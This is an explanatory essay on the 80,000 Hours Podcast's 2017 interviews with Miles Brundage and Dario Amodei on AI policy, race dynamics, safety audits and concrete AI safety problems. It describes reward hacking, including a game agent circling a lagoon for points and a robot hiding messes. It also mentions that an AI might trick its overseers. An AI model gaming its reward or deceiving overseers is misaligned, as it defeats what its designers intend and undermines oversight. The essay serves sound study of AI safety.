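# The 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2017 and its first interviews on artificial intelligence

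## How and why 80,000 Hours started a podcast in 2017

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview programme about global problems and careers that might help solve them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that has given career advice since 2011 to people who want their work to do good. The name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, hosted the first episode in June 2017, an interview on AI policy with Miles Brundage of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The third, in July, was with Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, on AI progress and safety. One claim about the show is that long interviews like these introduced the effective altruism audience to the risks of advanced AI. Testing this claim requires knowing whom the show's makers wanted to reach in 2017 and how much of what they released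 was about AI.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. In *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement*, Wiblin (2017) granted that someone who read about the movement for fifteen minutes or an hour would mostly come across bed nets (a cheap protection against malaria) and quantification, although people inside it had long discussed big technological challenges too. Wiblin, an economist by training, had been executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to his biography at 80,000 Hours, before he changed jobs in 2015. The Centre and 80,000 Hours were legally one entity but ran separately for most purposes.

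### From beginners to priority paths

80,000 Hours judged its work by "plan changes". It recorded one when a person reported switching career plans because of the organisation and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 by size. The figures in 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) explain why staff changed strategy. During 2016, the yearly number of new changes rated 1 rose from 144 to 653, while the number rated 10 rose only from 11 to 19. Many people were making small adjustments, such as choosing a different graduate programme, but few were reaching the jobs that 80,000 Hours thought mattered most.

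For 2017, the 80,000 Hours staff shifted their focus from recruiting beginners to what they called "upgrading", which meant moving engaged readers into priority paths, the types of career they judged especially valuable. Their first explicit list of these paths, written that year, included AI safety policy and strategy, work on biological risks such as engineered pandemics, expertise on China, and research on decision-making.

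The change of direction took a few months to settle. Staff began the year aiming to triple a weighted total of all plan changes, a target that small changes could do a lot to meet. They then dropped it, and admitted that they would have missed it anyway. In February they stopped giving workshops to focus on coaching, which was free one-on-one career advice for selected applicants. They had noticed that an appeal at the end of a specialist article drew unusually promising people. Their article on AI as a global problem, which had about 3,000 visitors a month, ended with an offer of help for anyone who wanted to work in AI safety, and it brought in one or two great candidates each month. From June they tracked their progress only by plan changes rated 10.

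80,000 Hours used the podcast as one more kind of specialist content. The organisation described its process as choosing priority paths, publishing material on why and how to enter them, promoting that material to its existing audience and the effective altruism community, and asking readers to apply for coaching. The material was mainly articles, "as well as our podcast". Staff also counted most episodes as research, because the interviews taught them how people get into these fields. By the end of the year they had released 15 episodes, 10 of them on top priority paths.

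The show's makers were mostly aiming at people who already knew of effective altruism. Even people who knew the movement well might have had no idea why anyone in it worried about AI, so the show could have introduced them to the subject. But under this plan, it would have done far more to deepen an existing audience's interest than to create a new audience.

### An idea born of laziness

Wiblin's own explanation is much less strategic. Around 2021, he and the show's producer, Keiran Harris, talked to two students from the effective altruism group at Georgetown University, in a conversation 80,000 Hours later released. Wiblin told them the show was "born primarily out of laziness on my part". He said the organisation had started looking closely at particular global problems, and the only way to learn the most relevant things was to ask people working on them. He was constantly interviewing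 experts and condensing what they said into articles, which was a lot of work. He remembered thinking, "Can't I just not write these articles?", and put up the recordings instead.

Much of the evidence from 2017 supports him. Introducing the third episode, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) apologised for the sound quality on his end and told listeners that the team was "still figuring out" how podcasts could best help its readers. The second episode was a conversation from 2015, taken from "the dusty 80,000 Hours archives", according to the notes to Wiblin and Whittlestone's *David Spiegelhalter on risk, stats and improving understanding of science* (2017). The feed also holds four older recordings, dated December 2015 to June 2016, on subjects such as founding a start-up and taking an economics PhD, so the habit of recording conversations began well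 before the numbered show.

The first episode fits his story less well, because it did not save anyone from writing an article. Brundage had already written a long guide to careers in AI policy for the organisation, and in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) explained that he did the interview to ask the questions he still had after the guide. By September, other people were also influencing the choice of subjects. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Wiblin (2017) said that colleagues had been "hammering away" at him for months to make the episode with Ord, a philosopher.

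Neither source is neutral. The 2021 version is a funny story told four years later, and the 2017 review was partly an appeal to donors for $1.02m, which gave 80,000 Hours a reason to make things look planned. The two accounts are compatible. Laziness explains the choice of audio, which was the easiest way to publish what Wiblin was learning anyway. The strategy better explains the choice of guests and the invitations to apply for coaching that came with them. When 80,000 Hours explained how its plans had changed that year, it discussed the abandoned target and the end of the workshops but did not mention a decision to launch a show. It seems to have started the podcast without much planning and found a use for it later.

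### The episodes of 2017

The 80,000 Hours podcast feed has 14 numbered episodes up to 13 November 2017. *Phil Tetlock on how chimps beat Berkeley undergrads* (2017) followed a week later, bringing the total to the 15 in the annual review.

| No. | Date (2017) | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 June (6 June on the website) | Miles Brundage | AI policy and strategy |
| 2 | 21 June | David Spiegelhalter | Risk, statistics and public understanding of science |
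| 3 | 21 July | Dario Amodei | OpenAI, AI progress and AI safety |
| 4 | 23 August | Howie Lempel | Pandemics |
| 5 | 28 August | Alex Gordon-Brown | Quantitative trading in order to donate |
| 6 | 6 September | Toby Ord | The long-term future of humanity |
| 7 | 13 September | Julia Galef | Improving human judgment |
| 8 | 27 September | Lewis Bollard | Factory farming |
| 9 | 4 October | Christine Peterson | Computer security and risks from new technologies |
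| 10 | 11 October | Nick Beckstead | Spending billions to prevent human extinction |
| 11 | 17 October | Spencer Greenberg | Faster social science, and harm done by start-ups |
| 12 | 25 October | Beth Cameron | Preventing pandemics |
| 13 | 31 October | Claire Walsh | Testing which policies work |
| 14 | 13 November | Sharon Nuñez and Jose Valle | Undercover investigations of animal abuse |
| 15 | 20 November | Philip Tetlock | Forecasting and when to defer to experts |

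Number 16, with Michelle Hutchinson on global priorities research, appears without a date in the episode index of 80,000 Hours.

Two of the fifteen episodes were mainly about AI, and both were among the three released in the first seven weeks. Pandemics and the treatment of animals also got two episodes each. The pace picked up in late August, with twelve episodes in just under thirteen weeks. 80,000 Hours counted ten episodes as covering "priority paths" but did not name them. If the Brundage and Amodei interviews were the AI episodes among them, the other eight were about something else.

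AI did come up elsewhere. Ord named it, along with synthetic biology, as a technology that could threaten humanity's survival. 80000_Hours' *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks* (2017), the organisation's post announcing the Tetlock episode on a forum for effective altruists, included AI among the topics in its title.

Peterson discussed AI at greater length. She had co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers and benefits of new technologies, and she told Wiblin about its recent workshop on artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that could do most or all of the tasks humans can do. The workshop's premise was that people in the field had begun to expect such systems sooner. Some now saw a "non-trivial chance" of one in under ten years, though their central estimates were later, and Peterson concluded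 that AI organisations needed plans that would work on both short and long timescales. Wiblin asked whether the problem had turned out to be easier than people thought or whether companies were just spending a lot of money on it, and she said it was mostly the money. They then moved on to how her institute began and to nanotechnology, so AI was a substantial part of the interview but not its main subject.

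The Foresight Institute dates the recording to 13 August 2017, at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. Peterson's group had held the workshop just before the conference because so many of the people it wanted there were already coming to town, and by her account nearly all the groups working on the future of AI attended. The podcast had released three episodes by then. The movement's most involved members were already holding workshops about AI, so the podcast did not bring the subject to their attention.

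### What the early episodes were like

These interviews were long, though short by the show's later standards. Wiblin's conversation with Brundage ran for 55 minutes, and 80,000 Hours lists the one with Amodei at 98 minutes. The Tetlock interview lasted 84 minutes, the Ord interview about two hours, and the old Spiegelhalter recording 34 minutes. The website carried full transcripts of the Brundage and Amodei interviews. In the feed notes for the first episode, Wiblin directed listeners to the transcript, further reading and an application form for coaching on AI strategy careers.

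Both AI interviews included a lot of practical career advice. Wiblin asked Brundage about degrees, conferences and current vacancies, and he told listeners to the Amodei interview that the second half would include advice on getting into technical research. In the later conversation at 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said charitable funding let the show spend half an hour on what somebody should actually do, even if the audience for that part "might be six people".

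Wiblin made the early episodes almost alone. Harris, who had been copy-editing and doing odd jobs on the website, joined about fourteen episodes in, around November 2017 based on the dates above. Harris remembered the early posts as "very bare bones" and Wiblin as a bit stilted at first. Wiblin agreed, and said he had been anxious and had tried to sound like a radio presenter.

By 2021 the two of them described a quite different operation, with a four-person team making the show. Interviews lasted three or four hours, sometimes longer, because preparing took the same amount of work however long the guest stayed, and the freshest material often came in the third or fourth hour. An audio engineer removed filler words and false starts, then Harris cut weak passages and moved the best section to the front. Guests could see the questions beforehand, read the transcript afterwards, re-record sections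 and remove anything they disliked.

The 2017 episodes were not necessarily made this way. The AI interviews are too short to have come from very long recording sessions, unless Wiblin discarded hours of tape without an editor's help. The Brundage transcript also suggests light editing. When Wiblin asked what kind of person would be most valuable in the field, Brundage replied, "I don't really have an answer for that", and the exchange stayed in. Harris later gave almost exactly this sort of reply as an example of what gets cut. Neither Wiblin nor Harris said when guests were first allowed to remove material, and it remains unknown whether Brundage or Amodei could do so.

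### Whether the interviews were too soft

The main objection to the show's method concerns that right. Serious interviewing is usually thought to be at least a little adversarial, because pressure exposes the weak points in an argument or in the person making it. If guests can screen the questions and cut their answers, the audience hears only what the guests are happy to make public. Wiblin raised this objection himself in the conversation at 80,000 Hours and accepted the word "softball".

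He didn't think it was a problem to let guests take back what they had said. He argued that the team picked guests whose way of seeing things seemed worth learning, and that the hard part was getting them to explain it fully. That takes time, follow-up questions and a guest who doesn't feel threatened. Guests who can cut remarks later will say what they think, instead of spending the interview working out how each sentence might be used against them. He allowed that the powerful should sometimes face hard questions, but doubted that confrontation gets much out of anyone with media training. He avoided politicians and people in powerful posts with many stakeholders to please, because they would have to cut anything interesting.

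Letting guests cut parts of an interview is a good way to encourage candour, where they really could do so. For the 2017 interviews, only the other part of the argument clearly applies, that the show should choose people worth hearing and let them explain their views. Wiblin also challenged his early guests. He asked Brundage whether anyone would follow through on a recent set of AI principles, and asked Amodei whether people were overblowing the risks. He raised each doubt once and let the guest answer, much as he later said he preferred to do, since arguing back and forth tends to go in circles.

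A better reason for caution is that the host had close ties to some of his guests. Ord was a trustee of 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin disclosed with a joke about sincere sycophancy. Wiblin (2017) told readers in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational* that Galef was working for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that supplied half of 80,000 Hours' funding that year. With such close ties, host and guest may share an assumption that neither thinks to question, and a more relaxed guest doesn't fix that.

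Wiblin acknowledged that because he let guests have the last word, listeners sometimes took his silence for agreement. He hoped they would work out his views over time from other episodes, though there were none when the Brundage interview came out in June 2017.

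## Miles Brundage on AI policy, June 2017

The first episode would have been a hard place to start for a listener who knew nothing about AI risk. About seven minutes in, Wiblin said the interview would try to go beyond 80,000 Hours' article on AI and Brundage's careers guide, and that anyone who felt confused could read one of them first. Brundage then mentioned wireheading (an AI system tampering with its own reward signal) and value misalignment without explaining either, and neither man argued that very capable AI might be hard to control. From about 22 minutes into the 55-minute episode, nearly every question was about careers.

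Brundage had recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute as a research fellow and was finishing a PhD at Arizona State University on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. He had worked on energy policy in Washington, then moved into AI because it seemed more neglected. His *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defined AI policy broadly, as the way society makes decisions about AI, whether in governments or companies. He estimated that less than 10% of the field's work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. Much more of it dealt with matters like driverless cars and drones. 80,000 Hours has edited the guide since the episode came out, so some of its current wording may date from after 2017.

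### Why developers might skimp on safety

Brundage told Wiblin that AI safety research was starting to produce results, but that few people had asked what would make developers use them. He thought this question was particularly important over the long term.

Brundage worried that making AI systems safer might reduce their performance. A developer can make a system more capable by adding hardware, data or sensors before anyone understands everything the system might do. A developer that waits for that understanding could lose its lead to a rival, and the lead might be very valuable, commercially or militarily. So a company or country that would rather be careful may still skimp on safety. Brundage didn't claim to know how large this trade-off would be, but he thought it might be significant.

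Brundage saw no point in asking developers to act entirely against their own interests, so he suggested an incentive to comply. AI developers could agree that anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to submit to safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. Developers would then have to take part to stay at the cutting edge.

Brundage said twice that he had not fully worked this out. He didn't say who would do the monitoring, or why the leading developer, which already has the breakthroughs, would agree to share them. He thought coordination was at least possible, because a fairly small number of organisations held most of the computing power and talent. He said they could slow down in the later stages of development and check each other's safety procedures, without holding back AI across society for long. Technical progress would help too, because developers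 would more easily agree on safety methods that demand little of them. Better coordination would in turn make more demanding methods easier to adopt.

### A race in numbers

The formal work Brundage cited on this problem was a paper from his own institute, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

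A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such hostile teams, with µ at 1, don't know how capable either of them is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. That extra chance is worth 0.01 times its safety level, since a win only counts if the AI works. But the cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Cutting therefore benefits a team as long as its safety is above 0.5, and both teams end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting. Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

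In general, safety settles at µ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Less hostility therefore helps a lot. If the two teams had an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, they would choose total safety. So does a larger µ, because dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, which matters less when teams differ widely in skill. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for fully hostile teams:

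| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A fully hostile team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

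Brundage called this a stark version of the race and saw reasons for more optimism, since the paper covers only certain assumptions, as any model does. That is a weak reason, and he didn't say which assumptions he would drop. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, questioned one of them, suggesting that developers might need some safety to make their systems work in the real world.

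The model also assumes that cutting precautions never makes a team less capable, which Brundage's own remedy would change. If a team that skimped on precautions lost access to computing power, its capability would fall, and a large enough fall would put it behind its rivals. But under the model, monitoring could make the race more dangerous if inspections showed rivals how close they were to each other. Inspectors would therefore need to show that a developer was being careful without showing how far along it was.

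### Misuse, governments and the Asilomar principles

Brundage was also writing a report on the misuse of AI, after a workshop that people from some AI companies had attended. He pointed to ISIS, which was already arming consumer drones, and expected more autonomous drones to let such groups do more damage. He was also concerned about authoritarian states using AI for oppression and companies using opaque algorithms to refuse loans. He expected people with few resources to do more and more with the technology as it spread. He hadn't decided whom to worry about most. Big organisations have the most skill and money, but voters or stakeholders can sometimes hold them to account, which is harder with a lone individual.

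Brundage wanted governments to hire experts who understood AI, but he feared that if they rushed to lead its development, they would treat it as a matter of national security and speed up the race. He preferred a more collaborative approach but admitted that nobody had a proposal ready.

The field did have principles. A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had led to an open letter that thousands of people signed, and to research grants with money from Elon Musk. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a more specific list of principles, which include avoiding arms races, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and not assuming that AI's capabilities will stop at any particular level. When Wiblin asked whether people would follow through, Brundage said there was a gap between principles this abstract and anything a person could do. It isn't clear, for example, how an individual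 stops an arms race. He still thought it helped to know the goals.

Brundage compared AI policy with AI safety research a few years earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had given safety researchers a shared account of the problem and some vocabulary, and concrete research agendas came later. Policy researchers now had a decent idea of what they wanted to avoid, and he hoped they would move on to specific proposals and formal models over the next few years. The comparison was encouraging for listeners choosing a career because it suggested that policy jobs would follow, as safety jobs had.

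### Advice for newcomers

Most of Brundage's advice was about entering a field with few vacancies and no standard textbook. He told listeners to apply widely, take jobs in neighbouring areas if they had to, and work on whatever they were weak at, whether AI or policy. He recommended AI conferences, most of them open to anyone who could pay, and a fellowship scheme that places people with technical backgrounds in the US government. He said people without much technical knowledge could contribute by summarising what others had written, for instance on surveillance in authoritarian states. He singled out only one vacancy, for a policy researcher at DeepMind. He thought jobs at AI companies were valuable because people in them could see which problems were coming up in practice.

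Near the end, Wiblin raised the possibility that newcomers would do harm. Badly designed regulation could make things worse, more publicity could intensify the race, and people without expertise could bring the field into disrepute. Brundage agreed that being too alarmist could discredit a person or a cause. But he said that there would be Terminator pictures whatever anyone did, and that staying out also had risks for people with something to offer. He advised people to talk to others in the field, look at surveys of experts and build their confidence gradually.

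This addresses the third worry but mostly not the other two. The written guide is better on publicity. In it, Brundage warned that promoting the idea that AI gives a country a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. He also favoured research over advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. That order seems sensible, and it meant that the episode served mainly to recruit researchers.

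### Brundage's proposals since 2017

Brundage later took the kind of job he had recommended. He led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile from IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies.

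By 2025 Brundage thought developers were already skimping on safety. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He granted that better safety processes explained some of the speed-up, but thought competition explained some of it too, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found.

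The same chapter includes his 2017 remedy in far more detail. Access to new chips, chip design tools and large-scale cloud computing could depend on meeting agreed safety standards, with auditors checking compliance. The offer of breakthroughs is still there, as "preferential access to certain AI capability insights". The big change is that in 2025 he gave much of the enforcement to governments, which could use export controls, tariffs and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. In 2017 he had described an arrangement between AI developers.

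He had also become much bolder about forecasting. He had told Wiblin it was very difficult to predict with confidence what would happen and when, but in the 2025 chapter he predicted that, without significant efforts to prevent it, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. In a February 2025 post about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he argued that superhuman AI would be easier and cheaper to build than most people thought and that nobody would monopolise it. The supply of advanced chips is still highly concentrated, so computing power is the more practical half of his bargain.

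He has made the most progress on monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent experts use private information to check companies' safety and security claims, and set out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, working on site under strict non-disclosure agreements. If that works, it would address much of the worry about rivals learning too much from inspections.

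Brundage connects this with the race. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he wrote that an important part of making AI go well is trust that competitors will all follow common standards, so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. He is still wary of too much government control, and thinks that requiring official approval before each release would rarely, if ever, be right for AI. He also argues for audits on grounds that people unconvinced by catastrophic risk could accept, noting that even an ordinary technology like electricity gets outside checks. This fits his 2017 advice not to sound alarmist, although he ended his 2025 chapter by warning of "a high likelihood of disaster".

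Others now want outside checks too, though nothing suggests they got the idea from the podcast. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had told Wiblin in 2017 that he hoped laboratories would cooperate, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, specialists doubted that evaluators who shared an office and social life with the staff would stay independent. They also objected to Anthropic, Amodei's company, keeping a right to redact sensitive findings. The same month, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI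 Safety* (2026).

The incentives have lagged behind. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors listed among the most urgent things still missing stronger reasons for companies to accept audits, which were the whole point of his 2017 sketch. The prospects are worse for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, which Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers politically untenable for both at present. China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential models and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home.

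## Dario Amodei on AI progress and safety, July 2017

The third episode was a much better introduction to AI risk than the first. Wiblin asked Amodei directly why anyone should be worried, and Amodei answered with examples a newcomer could picture, such as a boat in a computer game and a photo-labelling system. The conversation still got technical, and career advice took up roughly a third of it, according to timings published by 80,000 Hours.

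### OpenAI when it lived on donations

Wiblin interviewed Amodei at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The lab was a nonprofit, about 18 months old, with around 55 staff. Its main donors were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, through Good Ventures. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI might sell services to pay for more computing power, Amodei wasn't sure a nonprofit could sell things. He hadn't chosen the name OpenAI, but he took it to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Some people had wrongly thought it meant releasing software, or even giving everyone a copy of an AGI.

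Amodei had trained as a physicist and studied the brain, then switched to AI when it began to work well. He had built speech recognition systems at Baidu and worked at Google before joining OpenAI in mid-2016. Its technical safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, with a third person due within weeks, and he estimated that three or four people were doing such work. Most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet, and he was still trying to persuade them.

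### The case for AGI and the danger

Amodei argued for building AGI because human intelligence had produced every technology people have, but is itself more or less fixed. A machine that matched or exceeded it would speed up everything else. It might eventually give people control over their own biology and end disease and war, though he admitted this sounded "a little utopian".

He was much less sure how fast this would happen. A hundred thousand copies of an AGI built tomorrow might upgrade everyone's brain within days, or they might just be more people to talk to. Scientists have already made many of the easier discoveries, and experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. He guessed that machines could make things happen pretty fast, but didn't think anyone really knew.

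He traced the danger to two ordinary engineering faults, wrongly specified goals and unreliable systems. He said self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe, which means a hundred times fewer failures. An AGI would act in a far wider range of situations than a car. If it were running the stock market and made a mistake, the damage could take a long time to undo. He saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He worried separately about misuse, because a disturbed individual or a hostile state could do harm with an AGI that worked as intended.

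Amodei called catastrophe a tail risk and did not think it was the default outcome. He said there was maybe a better than 50% chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. When Wiblin asked whether people might be overblowing the danger, Amodei replied that nobody concludes that installing a fire alarm was an overreaction when a barbecue sets it off.

That is a fair defence of taking precautions, but fire alarms are cheap and people already know they work. Amodei granted that his own research might be irrelevant to the systems people eventually build, but he didn't mind, because it would still be decent machine learning research. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the phrase "tail risk", because it allows for a large chance that nobody will know how to make AGI safe when it arrives, even if that wouldn't always end in catastrophe.

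### Five concrete problems

Amodei had been unhappy that people in AI safety described the problem in abstract terms, such as utility functions and incentives, which gave researchers little to act on. Machine learning researchers tended to think the subject was about malevolent machines attacking their creators. He and five co-authors, including Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to give researchers something they could test. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

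| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | What Amodei told Wiblin |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Described it in general terms |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it can't see it | Told the story of the boat race |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it can't keep asking the owner | Described it as "scalable supervision" |
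| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Left it out |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Gave the accent and photo examples |

The boat race involved reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) first described the boat example. The aim of the game was to finish the course quickly, but players scored points by hitting targets along the way. The system circled a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the course. DeepMind (2020) used the same example to explain that rewards for intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn but can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

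Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have causes too general to blame on the designer or fix case by case. A designer who notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more might reward it for using bleach, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain. Side effects are also hard to prevent. If designers penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, it will try to stop people from changing things too. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but it is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box to suddenly do nothing.

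Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. Amodei said that a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American voices would understand Americans perfectly and do terribly with British or Indian accents. His other example was Google's photo-labelling system, which had learned mostly from pictures of white people and labelled a black person as a gorilla. As an engineer, he was bothered that the system gave no warning that the photo was unlike those it had learned from.

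Amodei skipped safe exploration, the problem of systems that try something disastrous while learning. He and his colleagues considered it arguably the most studied of the five problems. Designers can often handle it with a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but only if they can list the possible disasters in advance. Amodei added a problem that the paper hadn't covered in detail, transparency, or working out why a neural network does what it does.

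### Learning from human preferences

About three weeks before the interview, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write down. A short program can check whether someone has won at chess. Nobody can write such a simple test for good conversation, Amodei pointed out, and a long one would probably contain mistakes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a person's judgment instead:

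1. The system starts by acting at random and produces short clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or says they can't tell.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that fit the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the system to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person.

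The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are R1 and R2, the probability that the person will prefer the first clip is:

P(first preferred) = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. If the person then picks the second clip, training corrects the totals nearly three times as strongly as if they had picked the first, because the model had given that choice a lower probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71.

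Amodei's figures from memory were roughly right. He said that learning an Atari game took about 10 million timesteps and a few thousand human judgments, so a person needed to see less than 1% of the play. The paper's Atari runs lasted 50 million timesteps and used 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the play. This fits his percentage, but the share would have been at most 2.75% if the runs had lasted only 10 million timesteps, as he remembered.

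He also said that a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip from a few hundred judgments and about 30 minutes of clicking. It actually took 900 judgments and just under an hour. Contractors in the other experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, 900 comparisons take at least 45 minutes, so his estimate of half an hour was probably too low.

The method worked well on simulated robots, where training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

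The reward model could also teach a system the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgments at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score. It played endless rallies because the learned reward captured only part of the goal. People therefore have to keep judging new behaviour as it appears, but it may become too complicated for them to judge. Amodei told Wiblin that an AI might trick its overseers, and he called the method "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem.

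### Experiments or mathematics

These projects show how Amodei thought people could study AGI before it existed. He looked for problems that both weak and powerful systems would have, so that researchers could test solutions on the weak ones and update them as AI improved. The long-term version of the accent problem, for example, might be an AGI that has learned in a simulation and breaks things in the real world. He accepted that some of this work might not carry over, and that powerful systems would almost certainly have their own problems, but these were harder to identify in advance and he preferred to start with what he could test. He was suspicious of any work without an "empirical feedback loop", because people easily fool themselves.

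He contrasted this with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose safety research relied more on mathematics and formal logic. He said some people there thought that catastrophe was likely or almost unavoidable, or that avoiding it meant solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. In a more measured description from 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI studied problems that may arise in very advanced AI, including some covered in their own paper, but at a more philosophical level and without much application to modern machine learning. Both descriptions come from people who had chosen a different approach, and the interview didn't go into MIRI's reasons.

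Amodei's own examples support a good argument for the mathematical approach. A speech recogniser can pass every test on American voices and then fail on others without warning. A safety method could likewise pass every test on weak systems and fail on a powerful one, and if that failure is catastrophic, nobody gets a second try. A proof could cover situations that nobody has tested, but it only applies to the kind of system it describes, and in 2017 nobody knew what an AGI would look like.

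Amodei saw some role for mathematics in AI safety. He could imagine neural networks driving a logical reasoning system with formal guarantees, and he thought mathematical work would be more productive once people understood how it fitted in with current systems. He wanted everyone in AI safety to learn machine learning, if only so that the people who thought it could never be safe would know why. Experiments were probably the better choice at the time because they could quickly show that an idea was wrong, although they couldn't show that a method would keep working as AI became more powerful.

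### Careers, cooperation and timing

Amodei advised people who wanted to know whether they'd be good at this work to pick a machine learning model from a recent paper, build it themselves and get it working quickly, then do the same with many more. He said this was a good proxy for OpenAI's hiring test and would make up more than half of the job. Anyone who found it painful wouldn't enjoy the research, but it might be the right career for someone who got addicted to it. A 17-year-old could do it with a graphics processor costing about $1,000, and Amodei had considered giving the processors away. He recommended a PhD in machine learning to young students, but his co-author Chris Olah had never been to college, and Amodei hadn't done any machine learning until he was about 28.

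As a test, copying other people's models is unusually easy to run and hard to fake, but it covers only part of the job. It does little to show whether someone can define problems for themselves, which Amodei told Wiblin safety researchers had to do because nobody had established what success looked like.

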